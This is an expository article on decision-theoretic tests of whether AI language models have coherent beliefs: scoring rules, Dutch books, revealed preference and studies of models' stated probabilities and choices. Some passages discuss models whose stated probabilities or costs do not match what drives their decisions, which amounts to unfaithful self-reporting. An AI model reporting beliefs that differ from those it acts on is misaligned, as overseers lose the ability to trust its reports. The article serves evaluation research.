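# Testing whether an AI agent has coherent beliefs without knowing its utility function

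## Beliefs, utilities and the problem of an unknown utility function

Decision theory treats a choice under uncertainty as the result of what an agent believes is likely and what it wants. An outside observer can't see either. With a person, the observer can often guess what they want (most people prefer more money to less) and infer their beliefs from their choices. The observer has much less basis for guessing what an AI agent wants when it is built on a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have therefore turned to weaker tests, which check whether the agent's reports and choices could have come from some agent with coherent beliefs, whatever that agent wants.

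### A patient and three actions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests several language models on a diagnostic task. The model reads a short description of a patient, for instance a man aged 50 to 69, in hospital, whose electrocardiogram has a prolonged QRS duration (a sign that the heart's electrical signal is spreading slowly). The researchers ask whether the model can decide if the patient has structural heart disease, and which answer, yes or no, it would give if it had to. If the model says it cannot decide, they count its action as deferring. Otherwise they count it as diagnosing the disease or ruling it out. In a separate conversation, they give the model the same description and ask for the probability of disease as a number between 0 and 1.

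The *state* is the fact the agent is uncertain about, here whether the patient has the disease. The agent's *belief* is the subjective probability it gives to each state. With only two states, a single number p, the probability of disease, describes the whole belief. The researchers can't observe the belief directly, so they collect a *stated probability*, the number the model outputs when asked, which may or may not match its belief.

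A *utility function* assigns a number to each action in each state, measuring how good that action is in that state from the agent's point of view. Here is one with invented numbers:

| Action | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 0 | −4 |
| Rule out | −20 | 0 |
| Defer | −3 | −3 |

For this agent, a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring has a modest penalty whether or not the disease is present. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, would not change any of the agent's choices.

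The *expected utility* of an action is its utility averaged over the states, weighted by the belief:

EU(action) = p × u(action, disease) + (1 − p) × u(action, no disease)

Suppose the agent's belief is 0.4. Diagnosing has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4. Ruling out has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 0 = −8, and deferring has one of −3. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore diagnoses.

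A second agent is much more confident that the patient is ill but treats missing a disease as much less bad. It gives illness a probability of 0.8 and both kinds of error a utility of −10. Deferring lowers its utility by 3, as it does for the first agent.

| Action | Agent 1: belief 0.4, missed disease −20, false alarm −4 | Agent 2: belief 0.8, both errors −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | −2.4 | −2.0 |
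| Rule out | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Defer | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Both agents diagnose, and they rank the three actions in the same order, so asking for a full ranking would not tell them apart. But the first agent diagnoses whenever it puts the probability of disease above 0.25, while the second does so only above 0.7. If the second agent held the first agent's belief, it would defer, because diagnosing would have an expected utility of −6 and ruling out −4, both lower than the utility of deferring. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same medical task by its false-positive, false-negative and deferral costs, and makes the general point that different costs can account for the same choice under different probabilities.

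The difference between beliefs and utilities matters to anyone who wants to repair an agent. Suppose a medical model fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. More accurate probabilities would help in the first case but do little in the second.

The cost study suggests that asking a model for its utility function is a poor substitute for knowing it. The researchers asked four model set-ups from 2025 to report the relative costs they would use, then worked out which of three actions those costs implied, given the model's own stated probabilities. The implied action matched the model's actual decision in 24% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Costs that the researchers fitted to the decisions matched 61% to 82%, though this comparison favours the fitted costs because they were chosen to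 match.

### Paying for honest answers

Experimenters who study people face the same problem, and their standard workaround is to assume that the subject prefers more money to less. They then offer the subject risky choices, with payments that make it best to report beliefs truthfully. *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) surveys these methods.

The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a reward from the reported probability and the actual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected reward by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report lowers it.

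The quadratic rule is an example. Let r be the reported probability of disease, and pay 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the patient turns out to have the disease and 1 − r² dollars if not. For a person with belief p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. A person whose belief is 0.4 earns 76 cents on average by reporting 0.4, 72 cents by reporting 0.2 and 60 cents by reporting 0. Small changes to the formula can remove this incentive to report honestly. If the experimenter subtracts the distance between report and outcome instead of its square, the same person earns 52 cents on average by reporting 0.4 and 60 cents by exaggerating to 0.

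All of this assumes that the subject maximises expected dollars. If she is instead averse to risk and values a payment at its square root, her best report under the quadratic rule is about 0.42 when her belief is 0.40. Experimenters can remove this distortion by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, but they still have to assume that she wants the prize.

It is doubtful that a language model's utility is just the score it is given. Suppose training has left a model with a slight preference for sounding cautious about illness, so that its utility is its quadratic score plus 0.2 times the probability it reports. Its best report is then its belief plus 0.1. If its belief is 0.4, it will report 0.5, and an experimenter who took the score to be its whole utility would infer the wrong belief. There is also no well-established utility function to use instead of the score. According to *A Survey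 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of economists' consistency tests on language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject area, and are not evidence of a stable utility function.

The payment is the other weak point, because a prompt can announce a reward but it is hard to make that announcement credible in a simulated task, as Yamin and colleagues note in their paper on validating beliefs. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether promised outcomes motivate models. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted choices held back from the fitting 94% of the time on average. The researchers then gave each model writing tasks and promised that, if its piece won a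 competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Blind judges compared pieces written for an outcome the model ranked high with pieces written for one it ranked low. The pieces written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance.

The models could have written better, since the versions they wrote when the researchers simply urged them to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. They also took the sponsor into account, writing worse when success was tied to a harmful cause. Writing quality is quite different from honest probability reports, and a model might have real preferences but give no weight to a promise in a prompt. That would undermine a scoring rule just as much as a lack of preferences would, because the rule works only if the promise influences the model.

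### Three questions about a probability

Many evaluations of a model's stated probabilities test whether they are accurate. The usual standard is *calibration*, which means that the probabilities match how often the events happen. If an agent is calibrated, about 40% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.4 should have the disease. Checking this requires the true diagnoses.

An agent's beliefs have *probabilistic coherence* if they obey the laws of probability. An agent that assigns 0.4 to "this patient has the disease" and 0.7 to "this patient does not" is incoherent, because the two probabilities must add to 1. An examiner can check coherence without knowing whether the patient has the disease.

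An agent's stated probabilities can be calibrated and coherent without explaining what it does. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and an agent states a probability of 0.1 that each patient has it and 0.9 that each is healthy. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated and coherent. But if the patients it diagnoses are mostly ill and those it rules out are mostly well, the agent is clearly using information in the records that its stated probabilities leave out, so they don't explain its decisions.

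An agent can also be badly calibrated yet report the beliefs that drive its choices, as when it puts every patient's risk at four times the true figure and acts accordingly. Yamin and colleagues stress the difference between calibration and faithful reporting because training could teach a model to state distorted probabilities while something else governs its decisions. If a developer then corrected the stated probabilities until they were calibrated, the forecasts would improve, but the developer would not understand the agent any better.

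### Rationalising what an agent does

To *rationalise* a set of data is to show that some belief and some utility function of an allowed kind would produce it. A single diagnosis is easy to rationalise, as the example of the two agents above shows, but larger sets of data sometimes cannot be rationalised.

Suppose an agent rules out a disease when its stated probability p of the disease is 0.2, diagnoses it at 0.5, and rules it out again at 0.8. Assume that the stated probabilities are its beliefs and that it maximises expected utility. The advantage of ruling out over diagnosing is then a linear function of p, whatever the utilities are. Since the agent ruled out the disease at 0.2 and 0.8, the advantage is at least zero at both points, and so also at their midpoint, 0.5. But the agent diagnosed at 0.5, so the advantage there must be exactly zero, which is possible only if it is zero everywhere.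 The three choices are therefore consistent with maximising expected utility only if the agent is always indifferent between diagnosing and ruling out. This conclusion doesn't depend on how bad a missed disease is, and similar reasoning makes it possible to test an agent's beliefs without knowing its utility function.

The phrase "of an allowed kind" matters because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, as Wilder, a co-author of both medical studies, points out in an essay on the psychology of language models. If utility can depend on the patient's record as well as on the action and the state, we can rationalise any agent's behaviour by assigning, for each record, utility 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. An agent with that utility function needs no beliefs about disease. The two medical studies therefore allow utility to depend only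 on the action and the state.

A *representation theorem* connects rationalising to conditions that an examiner can check. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes such theorems as a basis for evaluating AI systems. Their general form is that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective rationalises it. The most famous example is by the statistician Leonard Savage (1954). As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), if an agent's preferences among all possible ways of attaching outcomes to states satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

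The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record the objection that the probabilities used to represent an agent need not be its actual beliefs. Savage's axioms also concern every conceivable comparison, while an examiner only ever has finitely many answers, so Andrews turns to results for finite data. By these results, if an agent's answers satisfy all the axioms, no further test of the same answers could reject the agent by the same standard of rationality. Passing does not make the agent good, since the belief and utility function that rationalise its behaviour could both be terrible.

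### Asking the same question many times

Language models have one advantage over people as experimental subjects, because a researcher can give a model the same patient record in any number of fresh conversations, with no trace of the earlier ones. A person asked the same question twice remembers the first answer, and stating a probability can alter the choice that follows. If a model diagnoses in 70 conversations out of 100, defers in 20 and rules out in 10, its estimated *choice probabilities* for that record are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The researcher can ask for the model's probability in a separate conversation, where the request cannot influence the decision.

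The estimates become more precise with more repetitions. The standard error on the 0.7 estimate is about 0.05 with 100 conversations and about 0.2 with five. In their validation study, Yamin and colleagues used 200 patient descriptions per dataset with five repetitions each and estimated choice probabilities by pooling cases with similar stated probabilities.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) develops another method, which computes choice probabilities from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This avoids sampling error but requires access to the token probabilities. It is also less direct for a model that reasons at length before answering, because the probability of the final word then depends on the reasoning the model happened to generate first.

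A test of coherent beliefs can therefore use an agent's stated probabilities, its choices, or both. An examiner with only the stated probabilities can check them against the laws of probability, for instance by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets at those probabilities that loses the agent money in every state. An examiner with only the choices can check them against the axioms of revealed preference, a method of testing whether choices fit some preference. An examiner with both, collected for the same patients in separate conversations, can check whether the probability the agent states could be the belief it acts on.

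## Tests that use stated probabilities alone

The agent in the earlier example gives probability 0.4 to a patient having a disease and 0.7 to the patient not having it. A bettor could sell the agent two contracts priced at those probabilities. One costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the patient has the disease, and the other costs $0.70 and pays $1 if the patient doesn't. The agent pays $1.10 in total and gets back exactly $1 either way, so it is certain to lose 10 cents, and the two contracts form a Dutch book.

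### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that such bets expose every incoherence. A Dutch book against the stated probabilities of a finite list of events is impossible if and only if those probabilities extend to a probability measure. This means that each possible outcome can be given a probability, with all of them adding up to 1, so that every event's stated probability equals the total for the outcomes in which it happens.

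One direction is easy to prove. If such a measure exists, every bet at the stated probabilities has an expected profit of zero under it. Any collection of those bets also has an expected profit of zero, so it can't make money in every outcome.

The other direction uses geometry. Each outcome can be written as a list of ones and zeros that records which events happen. If the events are "ill" and "well", the two possible lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent probabilities are the weighted averages of these lists, which here form the straight line between the two points. The agent's answer, (0.4, 0.7), lies off that line. A flat surface can always separate a convex set (one with no dents or holes) from a point outside it, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes of a winning set of bets. In the example the stakes are equal, with one contract sold on each event.

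De Finetti's theorem is the simplest of the representation theorems that Andrews proposes for testing AI systems. Because it covers every law of probability at once, a tester doesn't have to guess which law a model will break.

### The largest guaranteed profit

The theorem gives a yes-or-no answer, but the size of the best Dutch book also measures how incoherent the probabilities are. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the stated probabilities, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bettor buys bᵢ contracts on event i, with a negative number meaning a sale. The following problem finds the largest profit g that the bettor can guarantee:

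maximise g, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ g for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The last condition limits the total stake to one contract. Without it, the bettor could increase any profit without limit by betting more. A standard rewriting of the absolute values makes the whole problem linear, so ordinary linear-programming software can solve it.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) works through an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These events can't both happen, so the probability of a return between −1 and 1 should be 0.7833, but the model put it at 0.8167. The bettor buys a third of a contract on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a contract on the wide one.

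| Bet | Paid or received now | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy ⅓ of "−1 to 0" | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy ⅓ of "0 to 1" | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell ⅓ of "−1 to 1" | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later payments cancel in every case, and the bettor keeps the initial difference, 0.01113 before rounding.

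The largest guaranteed profit on a total stake of 1 is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any single probability. Suppose the outcomes have probability distribution π, which gives event i the probability (Mπ)ᵢ. The bettor's expected profit is then Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ), which is largest when the whole stake is on the event with the widest gap between (Mπ)ᵢ and pᵢ. By the minimax theorem, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest value that this widest gap can take over all distributions π. In the stock example, raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would work.

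The calculation gets harder as the number of events grows. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes, and checking coherence in general is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) therefore considers bettors who may combine only a few logically related statements at a time. These bettors can miss inconsistencies that appear only across a larger set of statements.

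### Whether the bets assume a utility function

Treating probabilities as prices seems to bring back an assumption about what the agent wants. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, call it the fair-price assumption that an agent that gives an event probability q will pay up to $q for a $1 contract on it and will sell one for $q or more. This is true of an agent whose utility rises in proportion to money, so that the values of separate bets add up.

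For many other agents, the price they would pay for a bet doesn't match their probability. Suppose a woman has one dollar, values her wealth at its square root, and believes with probability 0.4 that a patient is ill and 0.6 that he is well. Her beliefs are coherent. If offered only one contract, she would pay at most about 35 cents for one that pays a dollar if he is ill, or about 53 cents for one that pays a dollar if he is well. An examiner who treated these prices as probabilities would find that they add up to 0.88 and wrongly conclude that her beliefs are incoherent.

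This would be a serious problem if researchers inferred a model's probabilities from its bets, but in the tests described here they ask for the probabilities directly and calculate the profit themselves, so the model never bets. Coherence, the condition they are checking, can also be defined without referring to bets, money or utility. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines a set of probabilities as coherent if some probability measure gives each event its stated value, and measures incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent set.

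The bets did supply a reason to care about coherence. Hess and Levine describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that offers another. Under any proper scoring rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens. With the quadratic rule, the forecast (0.4, 0.7) has a total penalty of 0.85 if the patient is ill and 0.25 if he is well. The nearest coherent forecast, (0.35, 0.65), has penalties of 0.845 and 0.245. An agent that cares about neither money nor accuracy has no reason to mind being incoherent, but the test doesn't depend on whether it minds, because the examiner is only checking whether the numbers could be a coherent agent's beliefs.

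The choice of distance affects how bad a violation looks. The pairs (0.50, 0.52) and (0.03, 0.99) both add up to 1.02, and each allows a guaranteed profit of 0.01. Under binary KL divergence, which Hess and Levine discuss and which penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, the second pair is more than ten times as incoherent as the first. All these measures agree on which sets of probabilities are coherent.

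### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar ran the largest of these tests, with 365,100 requests for a probability across 15 models. They drew 100 combinations of a stock and a date from late 2025. For each, they showed the model the previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate conversation.

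The model they studied most closely, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, allowed a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002067 per unit staked. That is small, but rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of it. They picked this model partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials, and it had the lowest profit of the 15 models. The highest was 0.1994, for Mistral Small 3.2. On an average stock-day, no coherent set of probabilities comes within about 20 percentage points of all 14 of Mistral's answers.

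Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied far less than coherence, with mean squared errors ranging from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Some models were trained on data from after the forecast dates, which may have improved their accuracy scores. The correlation makes coherence a promising indicator of accuracy when true outcomes are unavailable, though it comes from a single forecasting task.

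Incoherence grew when the questions were more closely linked. Adding questions about two stocks jointly to the questions about each stock raised the mean profit by 0.00244. Adding questions can never reduce the guaranteed profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were logically linked. The more closely linked sets still gave higher profits, by 0.00097 for questions about two stocks and 0.0021 for questions about two days.

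Irrelevant remarks had larger effects, in some cases multiplying the profit about tenfold. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes raised incoherence significantly. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and from one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting, then gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

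The same note accompanied all 14 questions, so a note that only changed the model's opinion of the stock would not make its answers inconsistent. The inconsistency may arise because the model moves each answer towards the number it has just read. For example, if it moved answers of 0.4 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite a third of the way to 0.7, they would become 0.50 and 0.63, which add up to 1.13.

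### Separate conversations and shared ones

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the incoherence nearly vanished. Random variation was not the main cause of the original failures, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast using questions about future events, such as whether a film would get a critics' rating of at least 95%. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions, ten for each of three laws of probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the law being tested in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked related questions in a single conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

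A model that has its earlier answers in context can use arithmetic to make the next one consistent with them. For example, if it has already given a 0.3 chance of rain, it can subtract to get a 0.7 chance of no rain without any belief about the weather. Asking the questions in separate conversations is therefore a more demanding test of whether the answers come from a stable belief.

Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason to expect a model's stated probabilities to vary with the style of the question. Suppose half the training text comes from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will adjust its answer to match the style of the question. It might give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question resembles the first group's writing and 0.3 when it resembles the second's. A bettor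 can sell the model a contract on the claim for 70 cents using the first style, buy it back for 30 cents using the second, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text or a larger model would not remove the gap, because perfect prediction produces it. The result applies to a model that only imitates text, and later training to act as an assistant could narrow the gap.

A failed test can also have a less fundamental cause. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), incoherent reports mean either that the underlying beliefs break the laws of probability or that the method of asking doesn't capture them accurately. As an example of the second problem, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that less capable models sometimes use the same underlying quantity to answer differently framed questions, but express it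 on numerical scales that don't match.

### Averaging over an unknown fact

Some laws connect a probability now with the probabilities an agent would state if it learned more. Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether a patient's electrocardiogram shows a thickened heart muscle. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it does. She would put the probability of heart disease at 0.7 if it did and 0.2 if it didn't. Her probability of disease before seeing the result should then be

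0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

This is the *law of iterated expectation*. In general, if an unknown fact z must fall into exactly one of the categories B₁, …, Bₖ, then

P(disease) = Σⱼ P(disease | z in Bⱼ) × P(z in Bⱼ)

If the doctor says 0.5 instead of 0.35, her error is 0.15, or 30% of her stated probability.

Yamin and colleagues ran this check in their medical study. They asked each model for the probability of disease, of each value of a withheld patient characteristic, and of disease given each value. Any set of estimates will deviate slightly from the equality, so they compared the models with a random forest, a conventional statistical prediction method, which they trained on the true probabilities with and without that characteristic. They measured its errors in the same way. The language models' errors were typically much larger, but the random forest had an advantage because it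 learned from true probabilities, which already satisfy the equality.

No model was consistently the best on this test, and models whose choices fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily do well here. With only four models and four medical tasks, the study could have missed a modest relationship. But a model's choices can fit its stated probabilities even if those probabilities are incoherent. For example, a doctor might act on a 0.5 chance of disease even though her other opinions imply 0.35. Her probabilities would be incoherent, but 0.5 would still explain her decision.

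### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

If a patient's probability of disease is 0.4, the odds are 0.4/0.6. A test result three times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones triples the odds to 2, which is a probability of about 0.67. An examiner can ask the agent for the initial probability and the likelihood of the result in each group, then test its coherence by checking whether its stated probability after the result matches the calculation.

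Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, applied it to models with up to about 15 billion parameters that had not been further trained to act as assistants. They compared the change in log odds with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. The correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and rose with model size. But updates can be consistently too small even when the correlation is high, and every model updated too little. For the smallest and largest models in each family, the actual change was on average 30% to 48% of the implied one. At 40%, the patient's probability would rise from 0.4 to 0.51 instead of 0.67.

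More recent models do better if they can reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues had models play a guessing game in which they identified an animal from yes-or-no answers, and compared the models' stated probabilities with those implied by the models' own judgements of each answer. Without reasoning, the models soon departed from Bayes' theorem. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with it for up to ten answers. In a second game, about classifying fictional proteins, the researchers supplied the starting probabilities and the likelihoods. Models without reasoning ended up giving the right protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. The reasoning models came close to the exact answer, which shows that they can do the calculation when given all the inputs, but is weaker evidence that they update their own beliefs the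 same way.

An agent should also keep its probabilities steady, on average, when it learns nothing new. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one conversation. The model's own earlier answers are not evidence about the question, so its average probability for each option should have stayed the same, but it drifted for about the first five answers before settling. A stable average is necessary for coherence but not sufficient.

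### Coherence without information

An agent can pass all these tests while knowing nothing. Suppose a dogmatist gives probability 1 to disease and 0 to health for every patient. The two numbers sum to 1, so no Dutch book exists. The law of iterated expectation holds because any weighted average of ones is 1. Bayes' theorem holds too, because evidence the dogmatist considers possible can't change a probability of 1. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster is coherent whatever events an examiner asks about.

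Dragonevskiy's experiments suggest that models can seem coherent in practice without giving informative or well-calibrated answers. He trained small language models to avoid giving an adversary any profitable bets. In half of the first runs, the models collapsed into uninformative answers, so he had to add a training term that rewarded calibration. A model with 7 billion parameters showed almost no measurable incoherence, but it was also almost totally confident on most questions. He concluded that some of the apparent coherence of larger models comes from this overconfidence.

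## Tests that use choices alone

Economists who study shoppers have records of what people bought but rarely have stated probabilities. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a way to test such records for consistency. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. An observer who sees enough of her purchases at different prices can then check whether her revealed preferences contradict one another, without knowing her tastes in advance.

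### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper buys apples and loaves of bread on two days.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Cost of 5 apples, 2 loaves | Cost of 3 apples, 5 loaves | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $12 | $11 | 5 apples, 2 loaves |
| Tuesday | $1 | $1 | $7 | $8 | 3 apples, 5 loaves |

On each day, she could have bought the other day's basket and had a dollar left for more food. If she has some use for that extra food, Monday's purchase means she strictly prefers Monday's basket, and Tuesday's purchase means she strictly prefers Tuesday's. No fixed utility function explains both purchases.

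The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. Let xₜ be the basket the shopper buys at prices pₜ, and let pₜ·xₛ be the cost of another basket xₛ at the same prices. Basket xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ

A bundle xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of bundles leads from xₜ to xₛ and the shopper bought each one on a day when the next cost no more. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, xₜ cost at least as much as xₛ on the day the shopper bought xₛ.

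Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function rationalises it. The only condition on the function is that the shopper never runs out of ways to improve her basket. The proof also shows how to find such a function. If GARP holds, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

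Here uₜ is the utility of basket t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. A computer can solve these inequalities by linear programming. The resulting utility function is always concave, which for a single good means that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) points out that assuming concavity therefore doesn't make the test harder to pass.

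GARP does not distinguish small violations from large ones, so Afriat later proposed a graded measure, the *critical cost efficiency index*. It counts a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, Monday's purchase stops revealing a preference when e falls below 11/12, and Tuesday's when e falls below 7/8. Dropping either preference removes the contradiction, so the index is 11/12, or about 0.92. Roughly speaking, the purchases fit a shopper with stable tastes who wastes up to 8% of her money.

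### Payoffs in place of goods

Nothing in the shopping example is uncertain, so the purchases can't show anything about beliefs. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, extended the approach by treating a basket as a set of payoffs, one for each state. Suppose an agent has some tokens to spend on two contracts, one that pays out if a patient is ill and one that pays out if he is well. It makes two choices:

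| Tokens to spend | Price of $1 if ill | Price of $1 if well | Payoff it buys if ill | Payoff it buys if well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 tokens | 1 token | $5 | $2 |
| 3 | 1 token | 1 token | $1 | $2 |

These choices pass GARP. With 12 tokens the agent could have afforded the smaller pair of payoffs, but with 3 tokens it could not have afforded the larger pair, which would have cost 7. Both choices maximise utility if utility is the smaller of 2x + y and 2x + 2y − 2, where x is the payoff when the patient is ill and y the payoff when he is well. With 12 tokens, 2x + y can't exceed 12, and the agent's choice has a utility of exactly 12. With 3 tokens, 2x + 2y − 2 can't exceed 4, and its choice has a utility of exactly 4.

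Yet no single belief about the patient explains both choices. An agent that maximises expected utility divides its tokens so that the last one spent on each contract adds the same expected utility. Let q be its odds of illness. Let u′(x) be the utility of an extra dollar when the payoff is already x. Then

q × u′(payoff if ill) / u′(payoff if well) = price if ill / price if well

For the choice with 12 tokens, this gives q × u′(5)/u′(2) = 2. If the agent's utility for money is concave, an extra dollar is worth no more to it at $5 than at $2, so q must be at least 2. For the choice with 3 tokens, q × u′(1)/u′(2) = 1. An extra dollar is worth at least as much at $1 as at $2, so q can be at most 1. To make both choices, the agent would have to think illness at least twice as likely as health and also no more likely than health.

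In this case the contradiction doesn't depend on concavity. With 12 tokens the agent could have swapped its payoffs, buying $2 if ill and $5 if well, for only 9 tokens. Paying more for the larger payoff in illness makes sense only if it thinks illness is more likely than health. With 3 tokens the swap would have cost nothing, so it must think illness is no more likely than health. Echenique and Saito credit the general form of this test to Larry Epstein, who published it in 2000.

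Their own condition, the *Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility*, covers any number of states and choices. The examiner lists pairs of payoffs from the data, with the larger payoff first in each pair. Every state and every choice must appear as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. For each pair, the examiner divides the price of the larger payoff by the price of the smaller, then multiplies these ratios together. The axiom holds if the product is at most 1 for every such list. The balancing cancels out the agent's beliefs and the value it puts on an extra token, neither of which the examiner knows. In the example, the pairs are $5 if ill against $2 if well, from the first row of the table, and $2 if well against $1 if ill, from the second. The product is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, so the choices violate the axiom.

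Echenique and Saito proved that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if they can be rationalised by some belief that gives every state a positive probability and some concave, increasing utility function for money. The utility function must be the same in every state. The function whose choices passed GARP above violates this condition because it values money differently in illness and in health. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

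An agent with a stable belief can still fail the test. In one of Echenique and Saito's examples, an agent buys payoffs of (2, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (8, 0) at prices (1, 1). Those choices violate the axiom, but Echenique and Saito construct an agent that would make them while treating the two states as equally likely. It judges options only by their payoffs and the probabilities of those payoffs, but it doesn't maximize expected utility. An agent can also fail because it likes risk, since the theorem assumes concave utility, or because it dislikes unknown odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. Echenique's survey describes a method by Polisson, Quah and Renou that tests expected utility without assuming concavity.

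People often fail these tests too. Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most of their subjects' choices fitted some utility function, and that the subjects responded to price changes in the direction expected utility predicts, but not strongly enough to be consistent with it. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tests people's choices over three states against a series of increasingly strict theories and gives each theory a separate efficiency score. The strictest theory is expected utility with the three states equally likely. Comparing the scores shows which added assumption worsens the fit most.

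### A proposal to test and train AI systems

Andrews proposes applying both theorems, along with de Finetti's, to AI systems. An examiner generates artificial choice problems, collects a model's answers and calculates how far the answers are from passing. A developer could also use this distance as a penalty in training, so that the model learns to make more consistent choices.

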